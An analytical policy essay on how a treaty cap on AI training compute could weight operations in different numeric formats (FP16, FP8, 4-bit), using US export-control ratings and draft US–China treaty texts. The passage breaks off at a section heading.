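US export rules dealt with numbers of different lengths long before AI chips. In the late 1980s they rated computers by Processing Data Rate, essentially the number of bits processed per second. Exporters calculated it using the shortest numbers the machine could handle, with a minimum of 16 bits for whole numbers and 30 for floating-point ones. In *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a review for the US standards agency, Lawrence (1989) objected that this ignored machines that did better on longer numbers. She thought taking the highest rate over all lengths would better reflect a computer's abilities, the approach TPP now uses.

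Lawrence also described a dispute over bit length that could recur under a compute cap. One computer accepted 16-bit numbers but converted them to 32 bits internally. A draft Defense Department handbook counted 32 bits, but she considered 16 equally reasonable. The same question applies to some AI chips, which store numbers in FP8 and convert them to BF16 before multiplying. Under TPP's notes, the bit length is that of the inputs to the multiplication, which is 16 bits in this case.

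From 1991 to 2006, the rating was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. It multiplied a processor's speed by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits in each number:

adjustment = 1/3 + word length / 96

A 64-bit operation counted as 1, a 32-bit one as 0.67, a 16-bit one as 0.5 and an 8-bit one as 0.42. Halving the bit length reduced the weight by less than half, so a processor that could do two 32-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation scored a third higher on 32-bit operations.

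Counting short operations became a problem when ordinary PC processors gained multimedia instructions that did many of them at once. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this overstated the scientific ability of such systems by up to a factor of two. Clusters of cheap processors were rated as high as specialised supercomputers that mattered more to national security. The calculation had also become difficult, since it sometimes required a manufacturer's confidential design details, and even with these, experts could disagree about the answer.

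The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more, so a processor with no 64-bit arithmetic rates zero, however fast it is otherwise. The total is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long array of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives two Cray supercomputers as examples. A processor in the XT3, which is not a vector machine, performed 5.2 billion operations per second and rated 1.56 billion. One in the X1E, a vector machine, performed 18 billion and rated 16.3 billion.

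The 0.9 and 0.3 were rough estimates of usefulness for a particular purpose, based on the share of peak speed that each kind of machine reached on applications the government cared about, such as defence research and simulation. APP remains in force for computers, with a general threshold of 70 trillion weighted operations per second in the 2023 rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security still defines it in terms of 64-bit arithmetic. A chip without 64-bit arithmetic could therefore rate zero under APP and far above the licence threshold under TPP. Both results are reasonable, because APP is for scientific computing, which needs long numbers, and TPP is for AI, which can use shorter ones.

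The change to APP is also a precedent for agreeing on a counting rule internationally. The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, and all 40 members accepted it in 2005. China is not a member. But the negotiators were only choosing which exports to control, and a cap on their own countries' training runs would be harder to agree on.

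### From a chip's speed to a run's total

TPP measures how fast a chip can work. To measure a training run in the same way, an auditor would multiply each operation by its bit length and add up the results. The unit of this total is the bit-operation:

bit-operations = operations in each format × bit length of that format, summed over formats

No law with a training threshold weights operations by bit length. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 operations in any number format.

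| Format of the matrix multiplications | Average bit length | Bit-operations | Relative to FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 200% |
| FP16 or BF16 | 16 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 100% |
| FP8, HiFloat8 or INT8 | 8 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 50% |
| 85% NVFP4, 15% BF16 | 5.8 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 36% |
| NVFP4 throughout | 4 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 25% |

An FP8 run counts half as much as an FP16 run with the same number of operations, and the same as an INT8 run. An NVFP4 run that keeps 15% of its operations in BF16, as published recipes do, counts about 45% more than a pure 4-bit run, because the BF16 operations contribute about 40% of the bits.

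For an auditor who counts from the hardware, the calculation becomes

bit-operations = chips × time × TPP × 10^12 × utilisation

A cluster of 1,000 H100s running for 29 days at 40% of peak speed performs about 1.6 × 10^25 bit-operations in either FP16 or FP8, so the auditor doesn't need to know the format. But weighting by bit length makes an architecture-based count depend on the format, because the formula becomes 6 × parameters × tokens × bit length. A developer who reports FP8 instead of BF16 halves its total.

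Export licensing already includes part of this calculation. Under the regulations as of August 2026, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in an order. For 1,000 H100s, the total is 15.8 million. Multiplying that total by time and utilisation would turn a measure of capacity into a measure of use.

### Does the cost of an operation fall in proportion to its bits?

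Weighting by bit length assumes that a chip does twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. This is exactly true of the H100 and B200. The table lists each Nvidia chip's dense speed multiplied by the bit length, in TPP units.

| Chip | FP16 or BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 15,840 | none | 15,840 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
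| B300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

On Rubin, a BF16 operation takes 4.4 times as much chip time as an FP8 operation but counts only twice as much. The mismatch is larger for INT8, which has the same weight as FP8 but is far slower on Rubin. Chip time wasn't proportional to bit length on older chips either. The V100's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by bit length, was 2,000 in FP16 and about 500 in FP32. Huawei's Ascend 950PR comes much closer to proportionality, with results for BF16, FP8 and MXFP4 within 9% of each other.

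No single proportion is correct, because the resources an operation needs shrink at different rates in different parts of a chip as numbers get shorter. The resources needed to move and store a number are roughly proportional to its bits. Those needed for multiplication fall faster, since binary long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Including the leading 1 that the formats leave out, FP16 has 11 digits to multiply, BF16 has 8 and E4M3 has 4. A multiplication therefore takes 121 single-digit products in FP16, 64 in BF16 and 16 in E4M3. By that measure, an E4M3 operation takes a quarter as much work as a BF16 one, while an FP16 operation takes almost twice as much as a BF16 one, although both formats have 16 bits. The proportion also depends on how much of the chip the designer devotes to each format.

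Training in a shorter number format can save less chip time than the reduction in bit length would suggest. The FP8 runs in *MOSS* needed about 75% as much chip time as the BF16 runs, but would count as 50% as many bit-operations.

TPP uses a chip's highest result across number formats, so it can overstate the bit-operations in a training run. Rating Rubin at 140,000 makes sense for an export licence, since the buyer can use FP8 at any time. But if a developer trains in BF16 on Rubin, an auditor who multiplies chip time by TPP will overstate the bit-operations by a factor of 2.2. A treaty could fix this by listing a separate rating for each format, but the auditor would then need to know which format the developer used. The hardware-based formula avoids that need only for chips like the H100 and B200, whose speed doubles each time the bits halve.

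### How should shared scaling factors count?

The notes to ECCN 3A090 do not mention formats in which a group of numbers shares a scaling factor. They refer only to the inputs to the multiply operation. For NVFP4, the bit length of those inputs could be 4, 4.5 if the count includes the shared scale, or 5 if it includes the widening at the multiplier. The chip also has to multiply the 8-bit scale once for each group of 16 numbers, so a very literal reader could argue for 8.

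The bit length assigned to NVFP4 affects a chip's rating as well as a training run's total. A B200 performs 10,000 trillion NVFP4 operations per second, which gives a TPP of 40,000 at 4 bits, 45,000 at 4.5, 50,000 at 5 and 80,000 at 8. A chip's rating is its highest TPP in any format, so any bit length above 4 would make NVFP4 determine the B200's rating. The effect on a training run is smaller because the BF16 layers count the same regardless. For the run with 85% of its operations in NVFP4, counting 4.5 bits instead of 4 raises the total by 7%, and counting 5 raises it by 15%.

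Counting only the elements, at 4 bits, seems the best option. It treats MXFP4, NVFP4 and HiFloat4 identically, while a count based on storage would give MXFP4 a slightly lower weight than the other two. It also avoids arguments about circuit designs that chipmakers may not publish. It leaves out the small amount of work that the scales add, but this matters less than settling the question in writing before anyone has to defend a particular training run.

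### The case for a cap in bit-operations

Officials and chipmakers already know TPP. Exporters have had to calculate it since 2023, and MIRI's draft agreement uses it to define the size of a cluster. According to the 2006 guide to APP, a regulator needs a rating that is easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit, and expressed as a single number for each machine. TPP meets these requirements, since anyone with a datasheet can work it out. When choosing a replacement for CTP, officials rejected formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, partly because these needed more confidential data from manufacturers.

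TPP's familiarity may be less of an advantage with Chinese negotiators, who may not want it in a treaty because the Bureau designed it for rules that restrict China's access to chips. They would have less reason to object to the weights themselves, which depend only on bit length and so give HiFloat8 and FP8 the same value without anyone having to judge which is better. A new 8-bit format from either country would get the same weight as soon as it appeared.

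Counting bit-operations would also close some of the gaps in a cap on floating-point operations. INT8 training counts the same as FP8 training, so a developer gains nothing by classifying its arithmetic as integer. Packing two 8-bit products into one 16-bit multiplication doesn't lower the count either, because one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit operations. The longer input determines the weight, so shortening the parameters to 1 or 2 bits doesn't lower the count if the activations stay at 16 bits.

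### What happens when a chip rating measures a model

A cap of 1.6 × 10^25 bit-operations equals 10^24 operations in BF16. It allows a developer to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens in BF16, 33 trillion in FP8, or 46 trillion in NVFP4 with 15% of operations in BF16. FP8 training loses very little quality, so it allows nearly twice as much useful training as BF16. Even if each NVFP4 operation contributed a third less to training than a BF16 one, NVFP4 would still allow about twice as much useful training as BF16.

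Weighting operations by bit length works for export licences because FP16 and FP8 are two uses of the same hardware, which is what officials want to limit. A training cap is meant to limit the model, and halving the bits the chip handles does not make a model half as capable. Kumar and colleagues found that 7 to 8 bits is best when compute is counted in proportion to bits, so the weighting would give a developer at the cap an incentive to move from BF16 to FP8.

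Negotiators could set the cap lower to allow for this. At 8 × 10^24 bit-operations, an FP8 developer could perform 10^24 operations, but a BF16 developer could perform only half as many. Changing the cap would not remove this factor of two, because it comes from weighting operations by bit length.

The old CTP formula's adjustment for word length makes an 8-bit operation worth 0.83 of a 16-bit one, which is much closer than TPP's 0.5 to the near-equality that researchers have found in FP8 training. The closer match is a coincidence, since officials adopted the formula in 1991 for a different kind of computing, but it shows that a weight can depend on bit length without being proportional to it.

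## Could a treaty convert every format into one unit?

A treaty could give each number format an exchange rate, the number of BF16 operations that one operation in that format is worth. A run's total would then be

BF16-equivalent operations = exchange rate × operations, summed over formats

If the rate for NVFP4 were 0.7, a run with 8.5 × 10^23 operations in NVFP4 and 1.5 × 10^23 in BF16 would count as 7.45 × 10^23 operations. Counting every operation equally sets every rate to 1, and weighting by bit length sets rates of 0.5 for 8-bit formats and 0.25 for 4-bit ones. Negotiators could pick other rates, but they would need a basis for them.

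Negotiators could set the conversion rates by measuring how well each format trains a model, how fast chips run it, or how much energy it uses, or they could bargain. The first three methods give very different rates.

| Basis | One 8-bit operation | One 4-bit operation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal training loss | about 0.9 to 1 | about 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Peak speed, Nvidia B200 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Peak speed, Nvidia Rubin | 0.23 | 0.11 |
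| Peak speed, Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Energy per operation | 0.15 (INT8, compared with FP16) | no figure |

### Equal training loss

An equal-loss rate compares the operations that two formats need to produce equally good models. If a developer needs 1.5 × 10^24 operations in a 4-bit format to reach the loss that BF16 reaches with 10^24, the rate is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67 BF16 operations per 4-bit operation. This basis is the closest to the purpose of a training cap.

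For FP8 the rate is close to 1. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) reports on a 16-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 200 billion tokens, once in FP8 and once in BF16. The two loss curves were nearly indistinguishable throughout. In Nvidia's longer MXFP8 comparison, the loss gap was at most about a quarter of a percent. In Nvidia's 4-bit tests, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens. If the same relation holds for smaller gaps, closing a quarter of a point would take about 8% more tokens, so the rate is at least 0.93.

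The same relation gives a rough rate for NVFP4. A gap of 1.5% to BF16 implies 1.36^1.5, or about 1.59, times as many operations, which gives a rate of 0.63. A gap of 1% implies a rate of 0.74. Castro and colleagues' MXFP4 results give a similar rate by a different method. Their 4-bit models kept 64% of their effective parameters and 94% of their effective data, so matching an FP8 model takes 1 / (0.64 × 0.94), or 1.66, times as many operations, which gives a rate of 0.60.

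These rates apply to whole runs, but a treaty would have to apply them to operations. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 15% of its layers in BF16 and had a gap of just under 1.2%, which implies a rate of 0.69 for the run. If its BF16 operations count as 1, its NVFP4 operations have to count as about 0.64 to give the same total. An annex that listed 0.69 for NVFP4 and also counted the BF16 layers in full would overstate how much training the run did.

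The rate also depends on what the developer is allowed to change. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, an 8-bit model in effect keeps 83% of its parameters, so a developer who can enlarge the model needs about 1 / 0.83 times as many operations, for a rate of 0.83. A developer who has to keep the model at 220 million parameters can only add data, and with the constants they fitted, needs about 1.7 times as many tokens, which lowers the rate to 0.58. At 4 bits, the formula has no solution for a model of fixed size, since even unlimited data would not make up for the lost parameters. The formula is too pessimistic for today's formats, but a treaty based on equal loss would probably still have to fix the model size, the amount of data and the training recipe to get a single rate.

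### Peak speed

A speed-based rate divides a chip's BF16 speed by its speed in the other format. On a B200, an FP8 operation takes half as long as a BF16 one, so it would count as 0.5. On Rubin, it takes 4/17.5 as long and would count as 0.23. The Ascend 950PR's rate would be 0.53 using published speeds, which include its vector units, or exactly 0.5 using its matrix units alone. The Ascend 910C converts FP8 numbers to BF16 before multiplying them, so its rate would be 1.

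If each chip has its own rates, the number format drops out of a hardware-based count:

BF16-equivalent operations = chips × time × BF16 peak speed × utilisation

An inspector would not need to know which format the developer used, which is an advantage. But the treaty would then be capping chip time, so a developer on Rubin could do 4.4 times as many operations by training in FP8 without changing the count.

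A single rate for all chips would avoid this problem, but it would require a reference chip, and the choice could have odd results. The specification table that Wccftech reproduces lists Rubin at 0.25 quadrillion INT8 operations per second and 4 quadrillion BF16 operations per second. One INT8 operation would therefore count as 16 BF16 operations if Rubin were the reference, but as half of one if the H100 were.

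### Energy per operation

Energy use looks like a more objective basis for conversion than speed because it depends less on which formats a chip designer favours. *BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) lists energy estimates for chips made with a 7-nanometre process. One multiplication plus one addition takes 1.69 picojoules in FP32, 0.50 in FP16 and 0.077 in INT8. If an FP16 operation counts as one unit, an FP32 operation counts as 3.4 and an INT8 operation as 0.15. The list has no figures for BF16, FP8 or any 4-bit format, and it leaves out the energy used to move numbers to and from memory.

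BitNet is a near-binary model, in which each parameter in the main matrix multiplications is either +1 or −1 and the activations have 8 bits. Multiplying by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips a number's sign, so a matrix multiplication becomes a long series of additions, plus a few multiplications to rescale the results. Erben and colleagues used BitNet to show what an energy basis would do to the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues estimate

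FP16 Transformer: 5.21 (multiplication) + 2.45 (addition) = 7.66
BitNet: 0.06 (multiplication) + 0.14 (addition) = 0.20

The ratio is 38.3. Dividing the 6 in the formula by this gives 0.16, so the same parameters and tokens would count for about a thirty-eighth as much.

The calculation has a serious flaw as a measure of training. Wang and colleagues' figures are joules for running a finished model on a 512-token input, which involves only a forward pass. The footnote in Erben and colleagues' study calls 0.16 an inference coefficient, but it replaces the training coefficient of 6, and four of those six operations belong to the backward pass. BitNet keeps its gradients in high precision. If the backward pass runs as ordinary FP16 arithmetic, only the two forward-pass operations use less energy, and the coefficient is 2 / 38.3 + 4, or about 4.05.

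Instead of the 0.16, Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators count the operations a developer actually performs, without converting them into full-precision equivalents. This count is still slightly ambiguous, because BitNet's forward pass does one addition where an ordinary model does a multiplication and an addition. A literal count would give a coefficient of about 5. The table applies each coefficient to a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens.

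| Way of counting | Coefficient | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two operations for every parameter in each of three steps | 6 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Operations performed, with sign flips uncounted | about 5 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Energy, with an FP16 backward pass | about 4.05 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Energy, with the forward-pass saving applied to everything | 0.16 | 4.8 × 10^22 |

The run violates a cap of 10^24 under the first three counting methods but uses less than 5% of the allowance under the last.

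The 0.16 coefficient also varies. The same estimates give 0.21 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and 0.25 if the chip uses an older 45-nanometre process. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), on a later version of BitNet, reports a 71.4-fold energy saving at 7 nanometres, which would lower the coefficient to 0.08. The 71.4 equals the energy of an FP16 multiplication and addition (0.50) divided by the energy of one INT8 addition (0.007), so it seems to leave out the rescaling steps.

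Energy also has little to do with how much an operation contributes to a model's training. Wang and colleagues found that the gap in loss between BitNet and FP16 models narrowed as the models grew, and nothing in their results suggests that a BitNet operation contributes a thirty-eighth as much as an FP16 one.

### Bargaining

Negotiators could also agree on conversion rates without deriving them from anything. Export-control officials did something close to this in 2005, when they accepted rough weights of 0.9 and 0.3 for two kinds of supercomputer processor. Negotiated rates are quick to settle and leave no test results to dispute. But they offer no guidance for the next format, so every new chip could reopen the argument.

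A footnote in *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, part of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, suggests standardising on FP16 and adds that "appropriate conversion factors should be established". It also mentions a more fundamental unit, the number of elementary logic operations (AND, OR and NOT) inside the chip, but notes that these aren't commonly measured. The technical annex on counting, in the book's *Appendixes*, allows "FLOP or other units" and gives no conversion factors.

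Negotiators might set the rate for FP8 too low, because developers in both the United States and China can train in FP8 and would gain from a low rate. If each FP8 operation counted as 0.5 units instead of 1, each side could do twice as much FP8 training under the same cap. Neither would have a competitive reason to object, even though the cap would limit training less.

### The "whichever is higher" rule

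A draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already contains a conversion rule of sorts. It defines FLOP as either the equivalent number of operations in FP16 or the total number in the format used, "whichever is higher", but does not define "equivalent".

If equivalence means bit length, an FP8 operation is worth half an FP16 operation, but the total number of operations is higher than the FP16-equivalent number, so it counts as 1. A 4-bit operation also counts as 1. An FP32 operation is worth two FP16 operations, so it counts as 2. The rule therefore counts operations in every format up to 16 bits once and FP32 operations twice. Other meanings of "equivalent" change the count for formats above 16 bits and, on one chip, for INT8.

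| Meaning of "equivalent" | FP32 | FP16 | FP8 | 4-bit | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit length | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal training loss | about 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Energy per operation | 3.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peak speed on Rubin | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The FP32 figure for Rubin uses its speed for FP32 matrix multiplication, 400 trillion operations per second. The ambiguity matters little for large runs today, since few developers do their matrix multiplications in FP32. It would matter to a developer who trained in INT8 on Rubin if an inspector multiplied the total by 16. Bit length is also ambiguous for some formats, such as Nvidia's TF32 and Huawei's HF32, which software handles as 32-bit numbers but chips multiply at reduced precision.

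The draft also leaves open whether the comparison applies to each operation or to the whole run. Suppose equivalence means bit length, and a run does half its operations in FP32 and half in FP8. Comparing each operation gives an average of 1.5, because the FP32 operations count as 2 and the FP8 operations count as 1. Comparing totals gives 1.25, because the FP8 operations count as 0.5 and offset some of the FP32 count. Adding "for each operation" would settle it.

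MIRI's later report, by Scher and colleagues, uses the same definition and leaves the same term undefined. In a worked example, though, they calculate that 16 H100s running in FP8 at 50% utilisation would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, which is correct only if each FP8 operation counts as 1. If each counted as half an operation, it would take 14.6 days.

Setting a minimum rate of 1 is simple, and it makes disputes over the value of FP8, HiFloat8 or NVFP4 irrelevant to the total, as long as that value is 1 or less. But it also makes the count less accurate, because the rule never gives a 4-bit developer credit for the lower quality of 4-bit training.

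### Two units in one draft

Both versions of the draft treaty measure clusters differently from training runs. They define an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FP16 operations per second or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840. TPP is the export-control rating that multiplies speed by bit length. Parties would have to declare and monitor any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which the drafts give as 15,840 trillion FLOP/s or a TPP of 253,440. The number 15,840 appears twice by coincidence, since one is 990 × 16 chips and the other is 990 × 16 bits.

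A cluster exactly at the limit can do more operations per second in some formats than in others, and the cap on runs counts nearly all operations equally, whatever their format. The table's figures are for a cluster running at full speed throughout.

| Format | Operations per second | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| FP8 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 3.7 days | 1 year |
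| 4-bit, on newer chips with the same TPP | 6.3 × 10^16 | 1.8 days | 6 months |

The first two rows describe 16 H100s, which cannot do 4-bit arithmetic. The third describes a little over six B200s, which have the same combined rating. Real runs are slower, because chips do not reach full speed and 4-bit recipes keep some layers in BF16.

MIRI gives 730 days as the time a secret run to 10^24 FLOP would take on an unmonitored cluster. That figure matches FP16 at full speed. It also matches Scher and colleagues' example of an FP8 run at 50% utilisation, because FP8 is twice as fast but the chips run at half their capacity. With a 4-bit format at 50% utilisation, the run would take about one year.

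The definition is also ambiguous for newer chips, because its two halves give different counts. One Rubin is 4.0 H100-equivalents by FP16 speed and 8.8 by TPP. A group of three would escape monitoring under the first measure but not the second, and in NVFP4 at full speed it could reach 10^24 operations in about 110 days. The drafts say that a cluster's capacity is "based on the sum of per-chip TPP", which suggests the stricter reading. Scher and colleagues also consider lowering the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, which would restore the two-year wait at full speed for FP8, but not for 4-bit formats.

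### Does accuracy justify a table of rates?

The argument for exchange rates is that the simpler rules make predictable errors. Equal counting gives 4-bit training too much weight, and bit-length weighting gives FP8 too little. Rates of about 1 for FP8 and 0.7 for NVFP4 would remove most of both errors. Exchange rates could also cover INT8 and near-binary formats without a debate about whether those count as floating-point.

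But a rate is accurate only for the conditions in which it was measured, and those vary a lot. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Huawei's researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters in NVFP4. With only one scale factor per matrix, its loss was 3.29% above BF16's. Adding a Hadamard transform, which spreads out extreme values before rounding, cut the gap by 2.27 points, to 1.02. At 36% more tokens per percentage point, the larger gap implies a rate of 0.36 and the smaller one 0.73, although only the software around the format and model changed.

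A rule requiring all countries to test formats with one standard recipe would favor some formats over others, even though it would look neutral. For example, stochastic rounding helps NVFP4 but widened HiFloat4's loss gap by 4.56 percentage points on a 1-billion-parameter model.

Test scores would be a worse basis for conversion than loss. Huawei's researchers also tested the finished models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On Llama3-8B, the HiFloat4 model scored 4.96 points above the BF16 model, and the MXFP4 model scored 4.04 points above it. On the 30-billion-parameter model, NVFP4 lost 7.23 points. The researchers attributed the gains to noise. A treaty body that treated those gains as real would conclude that one MXFP4 operation was worth more than one BF16 operation.

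A conversion rate would also go out of date as training recipes improved. MIRI's draft might slow this down, because it restricts runs above 10^22 FLOP to approved techniques. If the approved list covered rounding methods, the treaty body could revise a format's rate whenever it approved a better method.

### Who would measure a rival's format?

Huawei's study is a fair example of how such a dispute would start. Its researchers compared Huawei's format with Nvidia's on Huawei's own machines. They left out one of Nvidia's four stabilising techniques, which is to use the same parameter scales in the forward and backward passes. They also put every linear layer except the output layer into 4 bits, although Nvidia had reported that its own runs fail without some higher-precision layers. They disclose both choices and applied them to all three formats, but Nvidia could still object that nobody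 trains in NVFP4 that way.

A company selling chips wants its format to look as good as BF16, but a government bargaining over a treaty cap would want its developers' format to look worse, because a lower rate permits more operations. Huawei's claim that HiFloat4 trains within about 1% of BF16 would then be evidence against a low rate for HiFloat4, and Nvidia's claims would count against a low rate for NVFP4. The obvious abuse is for a state to submit a badly tuned run of its own format. Using NVFP4 without the Hadamard transform, as in the example above, would roughly double the operations allowed.

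One remedy would be to let each state test the other's format and use the best result that either side can reproduce. Each state would have an incentive to find a good training recipe for its rival's format, and it would not need the rival's chips. Inspectors could simulate every format on neutral hardware, as Huawei's researchers did on their older Ascend chips.

Tests to set conversion rates between formats would still need many long runs. Huawei's team repeated training only for its smallest model, four times with different random starting points, and says the gaps of 0.08 to 0.14 points between HiFloat4 and NVFP4 could be chance. A gap of 0.14 points is equivalent to about 4% of a developer's operations, which is too little to justify a treaty dispute. Differences between recipes are much larger, but the rankings can change late in training. A test at the scale of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter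 comparison takes about 7 × 10^23 operations per run, most of the 10^24 that MIRI's draft allows for any model.

### What rate should a new format get?

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can propose changes to definitions, but either the United States or China can veto them. In an emergency, the body's head can immediately change thresholds and cluster limits for up to thirty days, but the emergency provision does not mention the counting rule. A new format could therefore go a long time without an agreed conversion rate, and until then the default rate would determine how much training developers could do in it.

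A default based on bit length would encourage developers to invent formats. A new 2-bit format would start at a rate of 0.125, so a developer could do eight times as many operations before anybody had tested whether they were less useful. Copying the rate of the most similar existing format is more reasonable. HiFloat4 could start with NVFP4's rate, since the two were close in the published tests, but negotiators would have to agree on what counts as similar.

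The safest default rate for a new format is 1, which treats an operation in that format as being as useful as one in BF16. That is the most the evidence supports for any format of 16 bits or fewer, and a developer who wanted a lower rate would have to justify it. The weakness of this default is that a country could veto a lower rate for one format after another format had received it. If NVFP4 had a rate of 0.7 and the United States refused to approve the same rate for HiFloat4, a developer using NVFP4 could do 43% more operations under the same cap than one using HiFloat4. Negotiators could prevent that by giving all 4-bit formats one shared rate, or by keeping every rate at 1 and accepting the inaccuracy.

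## How would one cap bind American and Chinese developers under each counting rule?

If a cap of 10^24 FLOP counts every operation as one, American and Chinese developers can train the same size of model on the same amount of data, though developers with Nvidia's newest chips finish much sooner. Weighting operations by bit length lets anyone who trains in 8-bit or 4-bit formats do two to three times as many operations. For now, that favours Nvidia's customers over Chinese developers who depend on the Ascend 910C, which has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Exchange rates based on training loss give results between those of the other two rules and, for 8-bit formats, close to the unweighted count.

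### The permitted model

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 6 operations per parameter per token, a developer who uses the whole cap can train it on

10^24 / (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.67 × 10^12 tokens,

or 1.67 trillion. That is about 17 tokens per parameter, near the ratio that makes the best use of training compute, so a developer under this cap might well choose a model of roughly this size.

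If the cap weights operations by bit length, with a 16-bit operation counting as one, the same model could train on 3.33 trillion tokens in FP8 or 6.67 trillion in a 4-bit format. Published 4-bit recipes keep 15% of the operations in BF16, which lowers the 4-bit figure to 4.6 trillion.

The example uses exchange rates of 0.95 for every 8-bit format and 0.7 for every 4-bit format. These illustrative rates roughly fit the loss gaps that researchers have measured, but they do not come from any proposal.

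| Format of the matrix multiplications | Unweighted | Bit-length weighting | Illustrative exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 or BF16 | 1.67 trillion tokens | 1.67 trillion | 1.67 trillion |
| FP8 or HiFloat8 | 1.67 trillion | 3.33 trillion | 1.75 trillion |
| 85% NVFP4, 15% BF16 | 1.67 trillion | 4.60 trillion | 2.24 trillion |
| 4-bit throughout | 1.67 trillion | 6.67 trillion | 2.38 trillion |

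A developer could use a larger allowance to train a larger model instead of only adding data. With 2 × 10^24 operations and the same 17 tokens per parameter, it could train a model with 141 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens.

The 6 in the formula is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, gives a typical range of 5 to 8, which would put the unweighted allowance between 1.25 and 2 trillion tokens. This uncertainty comes from model design, so it affects developers in both countries alike.

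### Chip time on an H100

An H100 running at 40% of its peak FP16 speed performs

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day.

One chip running in FP16 would need about 29,200 days to perform 10^24 operations. In FP8 the chip is twice as fast, so it would need about 14,600 days. But bit-length weighting allows an FP8 developer 2 × 10^24 operations, which would again take about 29,200 chip-days.

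An unweighted cap allows developers to train the same model whatever number format they use, though the chip time needed varies with the format. A bit-weighted cap instead allows roughly the same chip time, so the model they can train depends on the format. This cap is equivalent to about 29,200 H100-days, with time on other chips converted in proportion to their Total Processing Performance (TPP). An Ascend 910C working in BF16 is equivalent to about 0.79 of an H100, so a developer using 910Cs would reach the cap after about 37,000 chip-days.

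Bit-weighted counting fixes chip time only roughly, because some chips do not exactly double in speed when the bits halve. On Nvidia's Rubin, a BF16 run at the cap takes about 7,200 chip-days, while an FP8 run at the cap has twice as many operations and takes 3,300.

### Chinese and American chips at the same cap

The next table shows how many chip-days developers would need to use up their whole allowance, again at 40% utilisation. The NVFP4 rows assume that 15% of the operations stay in BF16.

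| Chip and format | Unweighted | Bit-length weighting | Illustrative exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, BF16 | 37,000 | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, HiFloat8 | 31,500 | 63,000 | 33,100 |
| Nvidia H100, FP8 | 14,600 | 29,200 | 15,400 |
| Nvidia B300, NVFP4 | 3,400 | 9,300 | 4,500 |
| Nvidia Rubin, NVFP4 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 2,400 |

Under the unweighted count, the 910C owner needs eleven times as many chip-days as the B300 owner to train on the same 1.67 trillion tokens. The 910C owner should get the better model, because BF16 loses less quality than NVFP4. At the illustrative rates, the B300 run is equivalent to about three-quarters as much training in BF16.

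With bit-length weighting, the B300 owner can use 4.6 trillion tokens, while the 910C owner can use 1.67 trillion. The B300 owner still needs only a quarter as many chip-days as the 910C owner.

Rubin is so much slower in BF16 than in NVFP4 that the 15% of operations left in BF16 take up about 60% of the "4-bit" run's time. Training entirely in FP8 would reach 10^24 operations in about 1,650 chip-days, slightly faster and with a smaller loss of quality. A Rubin owner under an unweighted cap would therefore have little reason to use today's NVFP4 recipes.

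Actual chip times could differ from these by tens of percent. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, calculates their training compute with the European Union's hardware-based formula. Utilisation ranged from 30% in a short trial to 85% in a phase that trained on long sequences, and the totals for the larger model imply an average of about 65%. At that average, the H100's 29,200 chip-days would fall to 18,000. *Thomson* and *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), a paper on scientific computing, both rate Nvidia's B200 at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 10% below the 16-bit speed per chip that Nvidia's 72-chip rack implies.

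The 40% utilisation estimate may be too high for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects them to fall short of their rated performance in practice, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. At 30% utilisation, the 910C would need 49,400 chip-days. Lower utilisation makes a run slower but does not change the permitted model under any of the three rules, as long as inspectors count operations correctly.

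### Who gains while the 910C is still in use

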